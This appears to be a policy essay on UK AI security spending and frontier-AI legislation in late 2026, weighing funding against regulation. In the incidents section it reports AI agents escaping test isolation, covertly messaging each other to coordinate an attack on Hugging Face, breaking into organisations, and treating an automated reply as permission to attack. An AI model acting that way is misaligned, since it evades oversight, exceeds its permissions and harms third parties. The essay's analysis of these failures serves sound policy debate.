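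Refusing the offer would probably make the lab worse at its job. Frontier companies restrict their public models' answers about dangerous pathogens, so trusted access may be worth more than the credits, and the lab could not simply buy it with public money. Two competing suppliers are also safer than one. The lab can protect itself further by making its software work with either company's models and keeping an open-weight model as a fallback. The government could help by publishing the credits' expiry date and the conditions the companies have attached.

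### The incidents behind the spending

Ministers announced all this after a summer in which frontier companies repeatedly lost control of AI agents they were testing. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from each other, but they found a way to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days before anyone noticed, and around 700 took part in the attack, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

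Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. It attributed the break-ins to a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left the models connected to the internet (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). Meta and Google each disclosed an escape from a test environment. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, one of which had hacked an Australian government website in June. In his October speech, Narayan said that a major attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable".

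The flaw in the programming language PHP was a different kind of incident, in which the AI did what its user wanted. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that Ryan Austin, a researcher at the security firm Calif, found the flaw with help from OpenAI's systems. Britain took 32 government services offline while engineers fixed it. A defender found the flaw first, but a criminal with the same tools might have kept it secret.

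In November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools. The department took some services offline but continued to pay benefits, and it had found no evidence that personal data had been stolen. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* adds that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Greater awareness may explain some of this rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

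The NERV Centre and the Cyber Shield are sensible responses to the PHP flaw and the attack on the benefits system. They do much less about the escapes, in which companies' own agents did things nobody had asked for. The Agentic Security Unit will deal with such incidents only after they start. This is a reason to put a larger share of the money into alignment and control.

Some escapes could have been prevented without research. Anthropic's models could not have attacked anyone over the internet if the test had been offline, and isolating a test computer is ordinary engineering. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable called the word "rogue" "a dangerous way of deflecting blame" from the people responsible. He has a point, and ministers should be wary of spending public money on problems that companies could fix by taking more care. Alignment research is more relevant to behaviour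 that poor engineering does not explain, such as GPT-6 Astra treating an automated reply as permission to attack.

AISI raised a larger worry when it wrote to Burnham on 29 November: human oversight may not keep up with the technology. AISI noted that companies already use AI to help build their next models, but considered it highly uncertain whether AI systems could eventually develop better versions of themselves without human involvement. If they could, repairing government websites faster would do little to address the risk.

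### The state of the law

By the start of December 2026, the government had not introduced a bill on frontier AI or given AISI a statutory basis. The closest legislation was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament. The bill tightens the rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

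On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers will settle the details through secondary legislation after consulting the industry.

Commentators disagree about how far the new power reaches. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order them to test their models and punish those that refuse. A developer could fall within the bill just because an energy company used its model. Miller describes in *Cyber security* a much narrower power to gather information when "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Chi Onwurah asked the minister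 for an example of what the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

Both are opinion pieces, and Miller works for a security company. The government's stated purpose is closer to Miller's interpretation. Even if Smith is right, the power would depend on a link between the developer and an essential service, and would not give AISI a general right to test every frontier model before release.

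Parliamentarians have proposed stronger measures. Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments on statutory powers for AISI. AISI still depended on voluntary cooperation when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported on 18 November, so the amendments do not seem to have succeeded. Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government opposed.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel wanted ministers to have a "kill switch", an emergency power to shut down data centres or AI systems. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported him. The government resisted a similar amendment in the Lords, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). The power would also do little about models running abroad, for example in Texas.

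In September, Sobel also introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round human authorities. Its second reading was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out that bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

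The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most complete proposal, calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the ten weaknesses the committee identified in the current arrangements. A new regulator would be able to demand independent checks on companies' safety claims, pause dangerous training, block a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

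Keeping the regulator separate from AISI is sensible. Companies may be more willing to show AISI their models' weaknesses if AISI cannot punish them, although they will know that its findings could reach the regulator.

### Does spending replace regulation or prepare for it?

A government might spend money to avoid passing a law, because companies and scientists welcome new funding, while regulation would annoy the companies and probably the White House. After Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained that his plans contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers. Even a requirement to report incidents was only under consideration, and it might apply to the victims of an attack instead of the company whose AI carried it out.

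Money also cannot fix most of the ten weaknesses the committee identified. It can pay for more testers, but it cannot give them a right to see a model, protect an employee who reports a danger, or make a developer liable for harm. AISI was already the best-funded body of its kind in September 2026, but that did not get it access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

Supporters of the government's approach can reply that regulation is useless without expertise, because a regulator that cannot test a model has to believe what the developer says about it. The new money will let AISI develop technical standards, and AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control when Britain leads the group in 2027. Narayan said in August that he would consider making pre-release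 tests compulsory if circumstances changed (ITPro's *Reports*).

Legislating too early is also risky. AISI's tests become outdated within months, so a law that named particular tests would soon be obsolete. Smith adds that regulation could leave British companies waiting for new models. She cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7 per cent must have had other causes, and the figures do not show how much a well-written safety law would delay releases.

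The government has been preparing for some time, which weakens its case for waiting. AISI has tested unreleased models since 2024, and lawyers were already expecting a dedicated AI bill that year. The pace of change is not a good reason to wait either, because ministers could ask Parliament for general powers now and leave AISI to update the technical standards.

Compulsory incident reporting would be the easiest place to start, and it would make the new spending more effective. Without this requirement, the £40 million Agentic Security Unit may learn about an escaped agent only when the company that built it chooses to report it or a victim notices the damage.
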